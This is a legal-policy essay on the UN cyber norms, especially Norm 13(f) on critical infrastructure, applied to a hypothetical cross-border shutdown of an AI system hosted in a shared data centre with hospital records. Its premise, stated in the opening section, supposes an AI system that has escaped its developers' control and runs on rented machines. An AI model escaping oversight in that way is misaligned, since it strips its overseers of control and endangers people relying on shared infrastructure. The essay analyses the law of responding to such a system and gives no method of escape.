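# UN cyber norms on critical infrastructure and hospitals, and whether they allow an emergency AI shutdown

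## The 2015 cyber norms and the shutdown problem

The United Nations cyber norms are eleven voluntary standards for how states should use information and communications technologies (ICTs). A group of government experts recommended them in 2015, and UN member states have since endorsed them by consensus. Under the norms, states should not, among other things, damage critical infrastructure that other societies depend on or harm the emergency teams that respond to computer attacks. None of the eleven mentions artificial intelligence.

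Suppose an AI system has escaped its developers' control and is running on rented machines in a commercial data centre. The data centre also hosts the patient records of several hospitals on the same power supply. A government in another country wants the system stopped and has hours to act. It could ask the data centre's country to have the machines switched off, or it could break in remotely and disable them itself, at the risk of disrupting the hospitals too. Do the norms allow the break-in, and do they expect the government to ask first?

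An *emergency AI shutdown* means urgently disabling the computers that run an AI system that a government believes is out of control. Other governments may not have seen the evidence for this belief or may not accept it. The *acting state* is the state that wants the system disabled, and the *host state* is the state whose territory the computers are in. The affected hospitals may well be in a third country, since data centres often serve customers across borders.

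*Shared hosting* covers data centres and cloud services in which many unrelated customers, called *tenants*, use the same buildings, power, networks and management software. A cloud operator can use software to divide one physical server among several tenants, so a hospital and an unrelated AI company may share a processor. The operator can usually switch off one tenant and leave the rest running. An outsider who breaks in may have much cruder controls, so a break-in could put hospitals at much greater risk than a request to the operator would.

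### The experts and their eleven norms

A Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, is a small body that the General Assembly sets up to study a subject and report back. There have been six such groups on ICT security since 2004, and four reached agreement, according to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The group that produced the norms had experts from 20 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and Brazil, Estonia, Israel, Kenya and Pakistan. Most of the experts came from foreign ministries. They met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and agreed on their report by consensus.

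The norms stand in paragraph 13 of that report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), under the letters (a) to (k). Hence labels such as "Norm 13(f)". In plain words, and with the four that bear most directly on a shutdown marked in the last column, they are:

| Norm | What it asks of states | Place in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 13(a) | Cooperate on measures that make the use of ICTs safer and more stable | |
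| 13(b) | After an incident, weigh all relevant information, including context and the difficulty of finding the culprit | |
| 13(c) | Do not knowingly let your territory serve for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs | **Territory norm**: addresses the host state |
| 13(d) | Consider how best to cooperate against terrorist and criminal use of ICTs | |
| 13(e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | |
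| 13(f) | Do not, in breach of international law, intentionally damage critical infrastructure or otherwise impair its service to the public through ICT activity | **Critical infrastructure norm**: restrains the acting state |
| 13(g) | Protect your own critical infrastructure from ICT threats | |
| 13(h) | Answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious ICT acts, and requests to curb such acts coming from your territory | **Assistance norm**: gives the acting state a way to ask |
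| 13(i) | Take reasonable steps to keep supply chains sound, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions | |
| 13(j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software and hardware flaws, and share the remedies | |
| 13(k) | Do not harm the systems of another state's emergency response teams, or use your own teams for malicious international activity | **Response team norm**: protects the people who would handle the incident |

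In the table, *ICT activity* is the UN's term for conduct using information and communications technologies, such as a remote cyber operation. *Critical infrastructure* means systems whose loss would seriously harm a society, and each state decides which of its own systems qualify. An *emergency response team*, often called a CERT or CSIRT, is the authorized body that detects and handles cyber incidents.

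The other seven norms are also relevant, particularly to how a state prepares for a shutdown. Breaking in through a software flaw that the acting state had kept secret would be in tension with Norm 13(j), and building a secret off switch into exported chips would raise questions under Norm 13(i). Once the emergency has begun, the four marked norms matter most.

### From recommendation to endorsement

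A report by twenty experts does not commit any state. The norms got their standing from a series of decisions by the wider UN membership, beginning in October 2015, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on behalf of 25 states, including China, India, North Korea and the United States. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, adopted the draft without a vote. The text is in the committee's report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015). The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 70/237 on 23 December, also without a vote, according to the United Nations catalogue entry under the same title (2015).

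In the resolution, the Assembly "welcomes" the experts' report and calls on member states "to be guided" by it in their use of ICTs. The operative paragraphs do not contain the word "endorse", although a group of states wrote in the *Joint OEWG proposal survey of national implementation* (2020) that the Assembly had considered and endorsed the report by consensus.

In 2018 the Assembly split the subject between another GGE, this time of 25 states, and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that every UN member could join. The OEWG finished its work on 12 March 2021. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation that follows the talks, delegates got there by dividing their draft into an agreed text and a Chair's summary, and moving the proposals that lacked universal support into the summary.

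The United Nations' *Final Substantive Report* (2021) is the agreed half. In it, states wrote that they had "agreed by consensus to be guided" by the 2015 report, whereas in 2015 the Assembly had called on them to be guided by it. They also repeated the critical infrastructure norm as a recommendation of their own. The 2021 report is the best answer to the objection that twenty governments wrote the norms for everyone else.

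The GGE followed in May 2021 with the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which explains what each of the eleven norms expects of states and what a government might do to put it into practice. The report is the nearest thing the norms have to an official commentary. Only 25 states wrote it, but in December 2021 the Assembly called on all members to be guided by both the GGE's report and the OEWG's, in resolution 76/19, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021). The United States and Russia sponsored the resolution together. According to Meyer's *Cyber Security at UN GA's First Committee 2021*, this ended the split between the two tracks.

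A successor OEWG met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its conclusions on 11 July 2025. In the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), states reaffirmed the earlier reports and the eleven norms. They also expressed concern that data centres and cloud computing services are increasingly vulnerable to malicious ICT activity, with potentially widespread consequences. This is the closest the text comes to the hospitals in the example. On AI, states observed that large language models have made malicious activity easier and underscored the need to keep AI systems safe and secure, but the passage does not mention a system that nobody controls.

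The Assembly adopted resolution 80/16 without a vote on 1 December 2025, according to the United Nations catalogue entry (2025). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, uses the stronger verb in its description, saying the Assembly "endorsed" the final report. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, takes over the talks from 2026, and UNODA scheduled the forum's first substantive plenary for 20–24 July that year.

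### What a voluntary norm commits a state to

Consensus at the UN means that no state objected strongly enough to stop the text. It doesn't require states to sign or ratify anything, and a government may let a phrase it dislikes pass for the sake of the whole. A state that joined the consensus has still accepted the eleven norms as the standard for its own conduct, and it can't credibly disown them later. Both 2021 reports also call on states to refrain from using ICTs in ways that are inconsistent with the norms. But joining the consensus doesn't commit a state to any particular reading of a disputed word, or subject it to a court, inspections or penalties. Even the survey of national efforts that the OEWG recommended in 2021 is voluntary.

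Camino Kavanagh's *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (UNIDIR, 2017) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity". A state that breaches binding law, such as a treaty or a rule of customary law, commits an *internationally wrongful act*, unless it can rely on a recognised ground such as consent or necessity. It must then stop and make good the harm. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to the breach. Failing to follow a norm has none of these legal consequences on its own, although the same conduct may also breach a binding rule.

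Voluntary norms are easily mistaken for binding rules. *States Should Not Attack Critical Infrastructure, National Emergency Response Teams*, a notice on the 2015 report from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, described the norms as ones that "prohibit" such attacks. The experts had written "should not", and only as a recommendation for states to consider. States have also used imprecise language. One paragraph of the OEWG's 2021 United Nations report refers to their "obligations under the framework" and includes the voluntary norms in that framework. Read alone, that phrase suggests that the norms are obligations. But later in the same report, states reaffirmed that norms neither replace nor alter their rights and obligations under international law, and do not seek to prohibit otherwise lawful action.

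Later debate among states also suggests that the eleven norms are not binding. Dominioni and Persi Paoli describe a persistent division in the OEWG of 2021–2025 between governments that wanted to implement the existing norms and governments that wanted new norms or legally binding instruments. The demand for a binding instrument would make little sense if the existing norms were already binding.

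A state acting in a hurry still has reason to care about the norms. One reason, given by the experts in the 2015 United Nations report, is that norms let the international community assess what states do and what they intend. If a remote shutdown also took three hospitals offline, the host state might want to call it a violation of sovereignty, but governments disagree about how that principle applies to cyber operations, and the legal argument could last for years. It could more quickly point to a norm that the acting state has repeatedly agreed to be guided by. Other governments could then condemn the operation, expel diplomats or suspend cooperation. These steps are unfriendly but lawful, and no one has to prove a breach of law before taking them.

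This account of the political consequences is an inference from the purpose states have given the norms. It is also weakened by the fact that the critical infrastructure norm covers only activity contrary to international law. The acting state can reply that its operation was lawful and the norm did not apply, which returns the dispute to the question of legality. That reply would be more persuasive if the state had asked the host state first and could show that the danger was real. A state whose own hospitals rely on foreign data centres has a further reason for care, because other states could use the same excuse.

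### Peacetime and armed conflict

Governments and scholars usually read the eleven norms as expectations for peacetime. Peacetime here means the absence of armed conflict between the states concerned, so it includes periods of sabotage, spying and open hostility. Once an armed conflict exists, a separate, binding body of law applies, called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. It requires the parties to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and gives hospitals special protection.

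No sentence in the 2015 report confines the norms to peacetime, nor does any in the norms chapters of the two 2021 reports or the OEWG's 2025 report. The 2021 experts wrote that humanitarian law "applies only in situations of armed conflict", a sentence that states quoted again in 2025. That limits when humanitarian law applies, but it doesn't imply that the norms stop applying when armed conflict begins.

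Some evidence still supports the peacetime reading. The experts presented the norms as a way to prevent conflict and keep the use of ICTs peaceful, and humanitarian law has far more detailed rules for war. But the critical infrastructure norm refers to a state's obligations under international law in general, which in wartime include humanitarian law, so the norm could still apply then without contradicting it. In the 2025 United Nations report, states also noted that ICTs had already played a part in conflicts in several regions, and they reaffirmed the norms without exempting those conflicts. UNIDIR's 2017 study describes UN efforts to shape conduct in both peacetime and armed conflict, but it covers binding and non-binding norms together, so it doesn't settle whether these eleven norms apply in wartime.

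The disagreement makes no difference for most shutdowns, because the norms apply on either reading when the acting state and the host state are at peace. The peacetime limit would matter if the two were already at war, or if the operation did enough physical damage to start an armed conflict. The hospitals' main protection would then come from humanitarian law, which binds the acting state whatever its view of the norms.

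## What the critical infrastructure norm forbids, word by word

Under norm 13(f), a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" ICT activity that meets two conditions. The activity must be contrary to the state's obligations under international law, and it must have one of two effects: it "intentionally damages critical infrastructure", or it "otherwise impairs" the use and operation of that infrastructure "to provide services to the public".

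Lawyers for the acting state would go through these elements one at a time, looking for one their operation lacks. We will assume for now that breaking into the data centre would breach some obligation and that the hospitals' systems there count as critical infrastructure. Both are open to argument, but the other words of the norm matter only if both are true.

The UN experts gave their reasons for the norm in paragraphs 42 and 43 of their 2021 report. They wrote that interference with critical infrastructure can have "cascading domestic, regional and global effects", raises the risk of harm to the population, and can escalate, possibly into conflict. They called this infrastructure the backbone of a society's vital functions and warned that losing it could have substantial human costs. All of these reasons concern the effects on people who rely on the infrastructure, whatever the attacker's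 aim.

### "Conduct or knowingly support"

If a military cyber unit breaks into the data centre, its state has conducted the operation. Weaver (2020), in *Submission of Australia’s independent expert*, notes that under the general law of state responsibility, a state also answers for bodies that exercise governmental authority and for private actors who work under its direction or control. Johanna Weaver was Australia's member of the group that produced the 2021 report, and she gave these views in a personal capacity while the group was still working.

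On her account, the words "knowingly support" stop states from evading the norm through proxies. The 2015 UN experts made a similar point more forcefully in the legal part of their report, writing that states "must not use proxies" to commit internationally wrongful acts using ICTs.

The acting state might give a private security firm a working exploit and stolen passwords. If officials also tell the firm which machines to disable and when, the firm is acting under their direction, so the state has conducted the operation. The case is harder if the state only hands over the tools and leaves the rest to the firm. The state knew what the tools were for, so "knowingly support" seems to fit. But the norm covers only activity contrary to "its" obligations, meaning the state's, and a firm acting on its own doesn't usually breach those.

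Weaver wrote that the activity must be attributable to a state. Read strictly, this condition would make "knowingly support" nearly redundant, because "conduct" already covers a firm's acts when they are attributable to the state. It makes more sense to treat supplying the tools as the state's own act and ask whether doing so breached an obligation. This reading fits the purpose Weaver gives for the phrase, but it is an inference that the experts did not state.

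They also left open what the supporting state must know. Knowing that the firm will break in might be enough to violate the norm, or the state might also have to know that a hospital will suffer. A state that lends its tools after learning that hospitals share the servers would have trouble defending itself under either reading.

### "ICT activity"

The norms concern how states use ICTs, so "ICT activity" most naturally describes the means of an operation, not its target. On this view, the norm does not cover cutting the data centre's power cable or bombing the building from the air, although either could take the hospitals' records offline. It does cover hacking into the local electricity company and opening its circuit breakers remotely. It also covers carrying malicious software into the building on a memory stick, because the software does the disabling. A remote command that turns off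 the cooling until the processors burn out is ICT activity too, even though the damage is physical.

This line is also an inference, because the 2015 and 2021 experts did not discuss physical means. The best evidence for it is the neighbouring norm on emergency response teams, Norm 13(k). The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) says there that states should not support "activity to harm" the teams' systems, without the word "ICT". The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of experts outside the UN, also wrote just "activity" in its norm protecting the core systems of the internet. Drafters who wanted to cover physical means could therefore have done the same. But the 2015 experts may have been thinking about ICTs throughout and left the word out of Norm 13(k) without meaning anything by it.

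A state that switched to physical means would avoid violating a voluntary norm but would commit a more serious breach of binding law. Bombing a building in another country, or sending agents to cut its power, raises graver legal problems than a remote break-in, including under the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

A government could more realistically get around the norm by giving an order to a company at home. Suppose a cloud company based in the acting state runs the data centre abroad. The government orders the company to disable the AI system, the company's engineers shut down a group of servers remotely, and a hospital in another country loses its records. The government could argue that it conducted no ICT activity, because it only issued a legal order and the company switched off its own equipment without breaking into anything. The hospital's government could answer that the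 engineers used ICTs on the state's instructions, with the same effect as a break-in.

The 2021 experts noted that some states host infrastructure that serves other countries, but they wrote about protecting it from ICT threats and did not consider government orders to its owners. An order to suspend one tenant's account looks like ordinary regulation, but an order to shut down a group of servers that the government knows serve foreign hospitals is much closer to directing an operation against those hospitals. A cautious government would assume the norm applies to the second order. Even then, the order may be lawful where a break-in would not be, and a lawful order would fall outside the norm.

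### Damage, impairment and services to the public

Wiping the disks that hold patient records damages infrastructure. Switching off the servers for an afternoon leaves the disks intact but stops doctors from opening the records, and "otherwise impairs" covers that harm. *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*, a UNIDIR study by Kastelic, describes a real case. In 2007 a cyber operation against banks and other targets in Estonia, where 97% of bank transactions take place online, kept people from using online banking but did no physical damage to the network infrastructure.

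Most methods of disabling an AI system would affect a hospital by making its systems unavailable. A state that only cuts power or network access therefore has to worry mainly about "impairs", while a state that erases storage also has to worry about "damages".

The norm sets no minimum severity or duration for an impairment. The Global Commission did set a minimum severity in its norm on the internet's core, which covers activity that "intentionally and substantially damages" the core's availability or integrity. The 2021 experts wrote of infrastructure being "significantly impaired or damaged", but only to explain why the norm matters. Read literally, Norm 13(f) covers a ten-minute interruption, although other governments would probably not object if no patient was harmed.

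The words "to provide services to the public" connect the impairment to the people who use the infrastructure. A hospital's patient records clearly qualify. A server the hospital rents for a long statistical study is a weaker case, since no patient is waiting for the result. In the OEWG's March 2021 report, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, states used the slightly looser phrase "supporting essential services to the public", which more easily covers systems that patients never see.

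The public that Norm 13(f) mentions can be in any country. The norms on assistance and on response teams refer to "another State", but Norm 13(f) has no such wording. The norm therefore protects a hospital in a third country as much as one in the host state.

### Which verb "intentionally" governs

The operators of an emergency shutdown would target one tenant and would prefer not to disrupt the hospitals. If a hospital loses service anyway, whether the norm applies may depend on which verbs "intentionally" modifies. On the *damage-only reading*, it modifies only "damages", so an impairment counts whether or not anyone intended it. On the *both-verbs reading*, it also modifies "impairs", so the norm covers only states that meant to damage or impair critical infrastructure.

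The word order supports the reading that "intentionally" applies only to damage. It stands directly before "damages", which has its own object, "critical infrastructure". "Or otherwise impairs" comes after that object and has a separate, longer one.

The 2021 report was written in English, and UN translators mostly read the sentence this way. In the French text, the second half begins "ou qui compromet" ("or which compromises"), and the repeated "which" separates it from the adverb. The Russian text has an adjective instead of the adverb, so the activity causes "deliberate damage" or "otherwise hinders" the infrastructure's use. An adjective attached to "damage" can't also describe the hindering. The Spanish text is less consistent, because the adverb follows the first verb in the norm itself but comes before both verbs in paragraph 42, where it could modify either one or both.

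These translations show how careful readers understood the English, not what the experts agreed. The Russian text also differs from the English by applying "knowingly" to conducting an activity as well as supporting it. This could point to a middle position, in which a state must know that its operation will impair infrastructure to breach the norm, but need not want it to. But "knowingly" might only mean that the state knows it is carrying out the operation.

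The reading that applies "intentionally" to both "damages" and "impairs" relies mainly on the word "otherwise". If impairing infrastructure is another way of doing what the first half describes, and the first half describes something intentional, then the impairment should be intentional too. The experts' own summary at the front of the 2015 United Nations report also supports this reading. Its wording is "intentionally damages or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure", where both verbs share one object and "intentionally" can easily apply to both. But the summary leaves out the condition about international law, so it is a loose restatement and weak evidence for a fine point of grammar.

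A better argument for the both-verbs reading is that damage that interrupts a public service also impairs it. If unintended impairment already counts, "intentionally" makes a difference only when damage has no effect on the public, such as the destruction of spare servers. The experts might seem unlikely to have added the word for such a small purpose. But it is quite sensible for the norm to cover the deliberate destruction of a hospital's backup equipment, even if the hospital keeps running, and to leave out accidental damage that no patient notices.

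The damage-only reading fits the words better, but a government could reasonably defend the other. The 2021 experts could have removed the ambiguity, but they repeated the ambiguous wording almost word for word in paragraph 42.

### Aim, foresight and recklessness

The both-verbs reading raises a further difficulty, because neither the norm nor the 2021 explanation defines "intentionally". Three states of mind are relevant to a shutdown:

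- **Aim.** The operators want the hospital's systems to go down, whether as an end or as a means. If the AI system has copied itself onto the hospital's own servers and the operators wipe those servers, they have aimed at them, however much they regret it.
- **Foresight.** The operators want to stop only the AI system, but they know that the hospital will lose service. For example, the only control they have reached switches off every machine in the room.
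- **Recklessness.** The operators know there is a real chance that a hospital depends on the machines, and they go ahead without finding out.

The table shows what follows when a hospital loses service, still assuming that the operation breaches international law and that the hospital's systems qualify as critical infrastructure.

| State of mind | "Intentionally" governs "damages" only | "Intentionally" governs both verbs |
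|---|---|---|
| Aim | Covered | Covered |
| Foresight | Covered | Covered only if foresight counts as intention |
| Recklessness | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Accident after careful checks | Covered on a literal reading | Not covered |

In a real emergency, a government would most likely foresee the harm to other tenants, since with good intelligence it would probably know something about them. Criminal law in many countries treats a result as intended if the person knew it was virtually certain. A government could reply that the norm isn't criminal law and that "intentionally" ordinarily means "on purpose". But to escape the norm, it would have to win the argument about grammar as well as this one about the meaning of intention.

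The bottom row shows the weakness of the damage-only reading. It seems harsh to say that a state violated the norm when it checked carefully and a hospital lost service through a connection nobody could have known about. The harshness is limited in practice because the operation must also be unlawful and the norm has no penalties.

Pure accidents may also be rarer than they look. Kastelic warns that the effects of cyber operations on critical infrastructure are hard to predict because so many systems depend on one another. He gives the non-cyber example of a failure in Germany's electricity grid in November 2006, which caused power shortages in 20 countries and affected around 15 million households. Because the effects are so unpredictable, a state that carries out a cyber operation can more easily argue that it did not foresee the loss of a particular hospital, but it will find it harder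 to deny that it knew it was taking a risk.

### Paragraph 46 and side effects

The 2021 UN experts dealt with side effects more directly in paragraph 46 of their report. They encouraged states to adopt domestic policies and laws for any ICT activity that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure or the delivery of its essential public services. These measures should ensure that the activity is consistent with the norm and the state's legal obligations, and is "subject to comprehensive review and oversight".

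The important words are "may impact", which cover possible effects, and "intentionally" doesn't appear in the paragraph. An operation against one tenant of a shared data centre should therefore be reviewed even if its planners hope it won't affect any hospital. The paragraph also covers "essential public services" separately from critical infrastructure, so planners can't skip the review just because the host state never designated the data centre as critical. It also includes activities that a state only supports, and here the experts left out "knowingly".

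Paragraph 46 does not forbid every operation with side effects. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F*, an online guide to the norm, overstates the national measures by describing them as ensuring that state activities "do not negatively impact" other states' infrastructure. The experts wanted states to check that such activities comply with the norm, and an activity can comply while still causing some harm. They also only "encouraged" the measures, which is weaker than the norm's own "should not".

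A year earlier, Weaver had suggested in her submission that states with offensive cyber capabilities should say so publicly and commit to using them lawfully, under a comprehensive framework of review and oversight. The experts kept the review and oversight, dropped the reference to offensive capabilities, and replaced public statements with policy and legislation. As a result, paragraph 46 covers rescue operations as well as attacks, and a government can't avoid it by describing an AI shutdown as defensive.

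The experts did not say what a review involves. For a shutdown, someone other than the operators would presumably find out who else uses the machines, compare the methods, and have the authority to refuse the riskier ones. Lawyers would examine the plan, and an oversight body could study the record afterwards. A government with only a few hours could carry out a shortened review if the procedure already existed, but it would struggle to invent one during the emergency.

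A review would also change the argument about intent. If officials learn from it that a hospital will lose service and approve the operation anyway, they can't claim that they didn't foresee the loss. Skipping the review may let them say they didn't know, but they would be ignoring the experts' recommendation in paragraph 46, and the state would still find it hard to present the loss as bad luck.

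### Criticisms of the wording

Critics began to question the norm as soon as the UN published it. Grigsby (2015) argued in *The 2015 GGE Report*, a think-tank commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the norm clarified very little because states define critical infrastructure so broadly that almost any disruptive cyber incident will affect some of it. He counted sixteen critical sectors in the United States, thirteen in Japan, ten in Canada and nine in Germany. The American list included film studios, so North Korea's hack of Sony probably counted as an attack on critical infrastructure.

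Weaver gives the best reply to Grigsby's complaint about the norm's breadth. Some states are reluctant to single out particular sectors, because a short list might seem to condone attacks on everything else. The breadth is therefore partly deliberate, but it leaves a state with little certainty, before it acts, about which tenants of a data centre the norm protects.

Grigsby also argued that the UN Charter already contains a norm against disruptive and destructive cyber activity, in Article 2(4), which prohibits the threat or use of force. But taking a hospital's records offline for a day may not amount to force. Norm 13(f) applies to breaches of any international obligation, so it can cover operations well below the threshold of force. A stronger version of his objection is that the norm adds no new prohibition, because it covers only activity that is already unlawful. It does, however,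 single out one kind of unlawful conduct that states have agreed is especially serious.

*International Law and the UN GGE Report on Information Security*, an analysis on the American law website Just Security, criticised the legal part of the 2015 report, not the norm's wording. It objected that the experts had not mentioned self-defence by name and had only "noted" the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, without clearly stating that humanitarian law applies. This uncertainty also affects the norm, because applying it requires knowing which operations are contrary to international law. The 2021 experts' statement on humanitarian law settled part of this, but it does little to clarify the law on a peacetime shutdown, where the disputed rules are mainly about sovereignty and necessity.

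Four years later, the complaint had shifted from the norm's meaning to its use. ICT4Peace thought states had done too little to put the norm into practice, and its *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019) called on governments, especially those with offensive cyber capabilities, to confirm publicly that they would respect it. The paper also paraphrases the norm loosely. It describes the norm once as a prohibition on operations that "deliberately damage" critical infrastructure, which leaves out impairment, and once as a prohibition on "cyber interference" with foreign critical infrastructure, which leaves out intent. Neither description mentions that the norm covers only unlawful activity.

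States have since done some of the practical work. Paragraph 46 gave governments a concrete task, and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a checklist for implementing the norms that includes a separate part on Norm 13(f) (ASEAN, 2025). But a government can adopt a review procedure or work through a checklist without making the public promise that ICT4Peace wanted.

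## When a shared data centre counts as critical infrastructure

Norm 13(f) protects only critical infrastructure, and UN members let each government decide what counts as critical in its own country. The UN experts wrote in paragraph 44 of their 2021 report that each state determines which infrastructures or sectors it deems critical "within its jurisdiction", following its own priorities and methods of classification. All UN members agreed in the OEWG's 2025 report, calling the choice each state's prerogative in paragraph 17, on threats, and paragraph 34, on norms.

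No state's list of critical infrastructure binds any other state. The host state decides whether a data centre counts, so the acting state cannot rely on having left data centres off its own list. The norm would protect very little if intruders could apply their own definitions to their targets. But these reports do not require a government to publish its list or notify anyone, so the acting state may never have seen the host state's list.

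In paragraph 45, the 2021 experts give examples besides health care: energy, power generation, water and sanitation, education, commercial and financial services, transport, telecommunications and elections. The list does not include data centres or cloud services, but the experts add that their examples do not stop a state from designating other infrastructure and do not condone malicious activity against anything they left out.

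It is less clear whether infrastructure needs a formal designation before the norm protects it. The 2021 experts wrote only that designation "can be helpful" for protection, and in 2025 states listed "voluntary designation" as a possible protective measure. This language suggests that a hospital can be critical even if its country has never drawn up a list. A commercial data centre is a harder case, because if the host state first called it critical after a break-in, the acting state could fairly reply that it had no way of knowing. The reports set no deadline for designation, so the argument would be about good faith.

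The 2015 norm refers only to critical infrastructure, but paragraph 34 of the 2025 report adds "critical information infrastructure" when it describes the harm the norm is meant to prevent. The term usually means the computer systems and networks that other critical services depend on, which describes a hospital's hosting fairly well. States did not rewrite the norm itself, though, and each state still decides what qualifies.

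### Three routes into the norm

A commercial data centre could count as critical infrastructure if the host state has designated it, if a critical service runs on it, or if it belongs to infrastructure that serves several states. Which parts of the building are protected depends on which of these conditions it meets.

If the host state has designated the data centre as critical infrastructure, the whole facility is covered, including, on a literal reading, the machines running the AI system. Wiping their disks would then intentionally damage critical infrastructure, even if every hospital system hosted there kept working. The acting state could reply that governments designate data centres to protect the services they host, and that an out-of-control AI system is not one of those services. The 2021 experts' concern for a society's vital functions supports that reply, but they did not discuss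 a facility that hosts both vital services and a dangerous system.

Even without such a designation, the data centre may host a service that is itself critical. A hospital that cannot open its patient records is less able to treat people, wherever those records are stored. In that case, the norm protects the hospital's servers and whatever they need to keep running, including shared power, cooling, networks and management software. It does not protect the AI company's own machines, so a shutdown that stopped only those would not affect critical infrastructure.

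The same reasoning applies to a hospital in a third country. That country can designate the hospital as critical infrastructure because the hospital is within its jurisdiction, even though the servers are abroad. It would have a much weaker claim to designate the foreign data centre.

Paragraphs 45 and 49 of the 2021 report cover cross-border infrastructure. The experts wrote that critical infrastructure "may also refer to" infrastructure that provides services across several states, and that it can be critical to health, among other things. They also warned that threats to such infrastructure could be destabilizing. In 2025 all UN members stressed the need to protect it. A group of data centres serving hospitals in five countries fits this description. A single ordinary data centre fits less easily, since the experts' example was the technical infrastructure that keeps the internet as a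 whole available.

The experts also did not say who decides whether infrastructure that serves several states is critical. If only the host state can decide, as paragraph 44 suggests, calling the data centre cross-border infrastructure adds little to the host's own designation. If the states that depend on it also have a say, the host could not remove the protection by leaving the data centre off its list. The second view better serves the norm's purpose, but neither report adopts it.

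Paragraph 20 of the 2025 report warns about data centres and cloud services, but this does not give them a fourth way to count as critical infrastructure. The paragraph is in the chapter on threats, and its list of vulnerable technologies also includes firewalls, routers and virtual private networks. Not every router is critical infrastructure, so the list can't work as a designation. The warning is better evidence of what states know, because a government that joined the consensus on paragraph 20 can't plausibly claim it was unaware that a data centre's failure might spread to other people's services.

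### National designations

Britain has made the clearest designation. On 12 September 2024 the government classed data centres as Critical National Infrastructure, the first addition to that category since the space and defence sectors in 2015. Its announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, covers both the buildings and the cloud operators that use them, naming Microsoft, Amazon and Google as examples. The designation gave data centres a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security agencies and coordinated help from the emergency services. The government said it would step in to protect patients' appointments and operations if an attack hit a data centre holding critical patient data.

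The British test is whether losing or compromising a piece of infrastructure could do major harm to essential public services, emergency systems, national security, defence or the functioning of the state, as Cook's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK* explains. The government applied this test to the data centre sector as a whole, so an acting state can know that Britain considers a particular data centre critical without knowing who rents space in it.

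Critical status did not bring any legal duties. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, says there were still no minimum requirements for the sector's cyber security or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create some for data centres with a rated IT load (the power supplied to the installed computers in normal operation) of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the data centre serves only its owner. The government expected the rules to cover about 182 third-party data centres and 64 operators, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *New UK Cybersecurity Measures for Data Centers and Managed Service Providers* (2025). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons was still considering the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026.

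A small commercial data centre could therefore be critical under the announcement but fall outside the bill. The announcement matters more for the norm, because the UN experts asked what a state deems critical, not what it regulates.

The European Union relies on two directives from 2022, neither of which uses the British category. NIS2, the cyber security directive, places cloud computing and data centre providers in its "digital infrastructure" sector and generally gives those that are medium-sized or larger security and reporting duties. The directive on critical entities requires each member state to identify organisations, in digital infrastructure and other sectors, whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. A data centre company can therefore have duties under NIS2 even if no government has identified it as critical. A host state in the EU could cite those duties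 as evidence that it treats the sector as vital, though an identification under the critical entities directive would be stronger evidence.

In Australia, a shared data centre's legal status depends on its customers. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, a commercial data storage or processing asset is critical if it is used wholly or primarily to serve government bodies, or to handle important business data for the operators of other critical infrastructure. It counts only if the provider knows about this use, and the Act requires the infrastructure operators to tell their providers. Two similar buildings can therefore have different legal status, and an outsider can't tell by looking which one is critical.

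Under China's rules on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, each sector's regulators decide what qualifies. They must consider how badly a loss of function or a data leak would harm national security, the economy or the public interest. They then notify the operator and the Ministry of Public Security, but the rules do not require them to tell the public or foreign governments.

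The acting state could learn from a press release whether a data centre in Britain was critical, but it might learn that one in China was critical only when Beijing complained. A cautious government would allow for undisclosed critical status everywhere, since none of the UN reports removes protection from infrastructure because its status is secret.

### A data centre used only to train AI

Suppose the AI system is running in a data centre that its developer uses only for training, which means building a model by running enormous calculations over data. No hospital or patient depends on it, and the public would not notice if it stopped for a week.

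It could still qualify in Britain. The 2024 announcement made no exception for particular uses, and the bill's thresholds are based on electrical power, not social importance. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for a developer that owns its building and 1 megawatt for a commercial data centre where a developer rents space. Large AI sites easily pass both. For comparison, a data centre in the city of Vladimir owned by the Russian technology company Yandex has a capacity of about 40 to 50 megawatts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

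Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*, another law firm's briefing, explains the higher British threshold on the grounds that a failure at a smaller company's own site is less likely to affect services many people rely on. By that logic, however, a building that serves nobody outside one company should not be critical at any size. The EU's NIS2 directive comes closer to this position, because its recitals exclude data centres that a company runs for its own purposes from the definition of a data centre service. In Australia, a training site with no government or critical infrastructure customers would not meet the customer test either.

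Norm 13(f) covers both damage to critical infrastructure and impairment of its "services to the public", so the method of shutdown matters even if the host state has designated the training site. Burning out the processors or erasing the storage would count as damage. Cutting the network connection or powering the machines down would leave them intact, and the site would have no public services to impair. A state that used one of these gentler methods would have a good argument that the norm did not cover its operation, although breaking into the site might still violate the host state's sovereignty.

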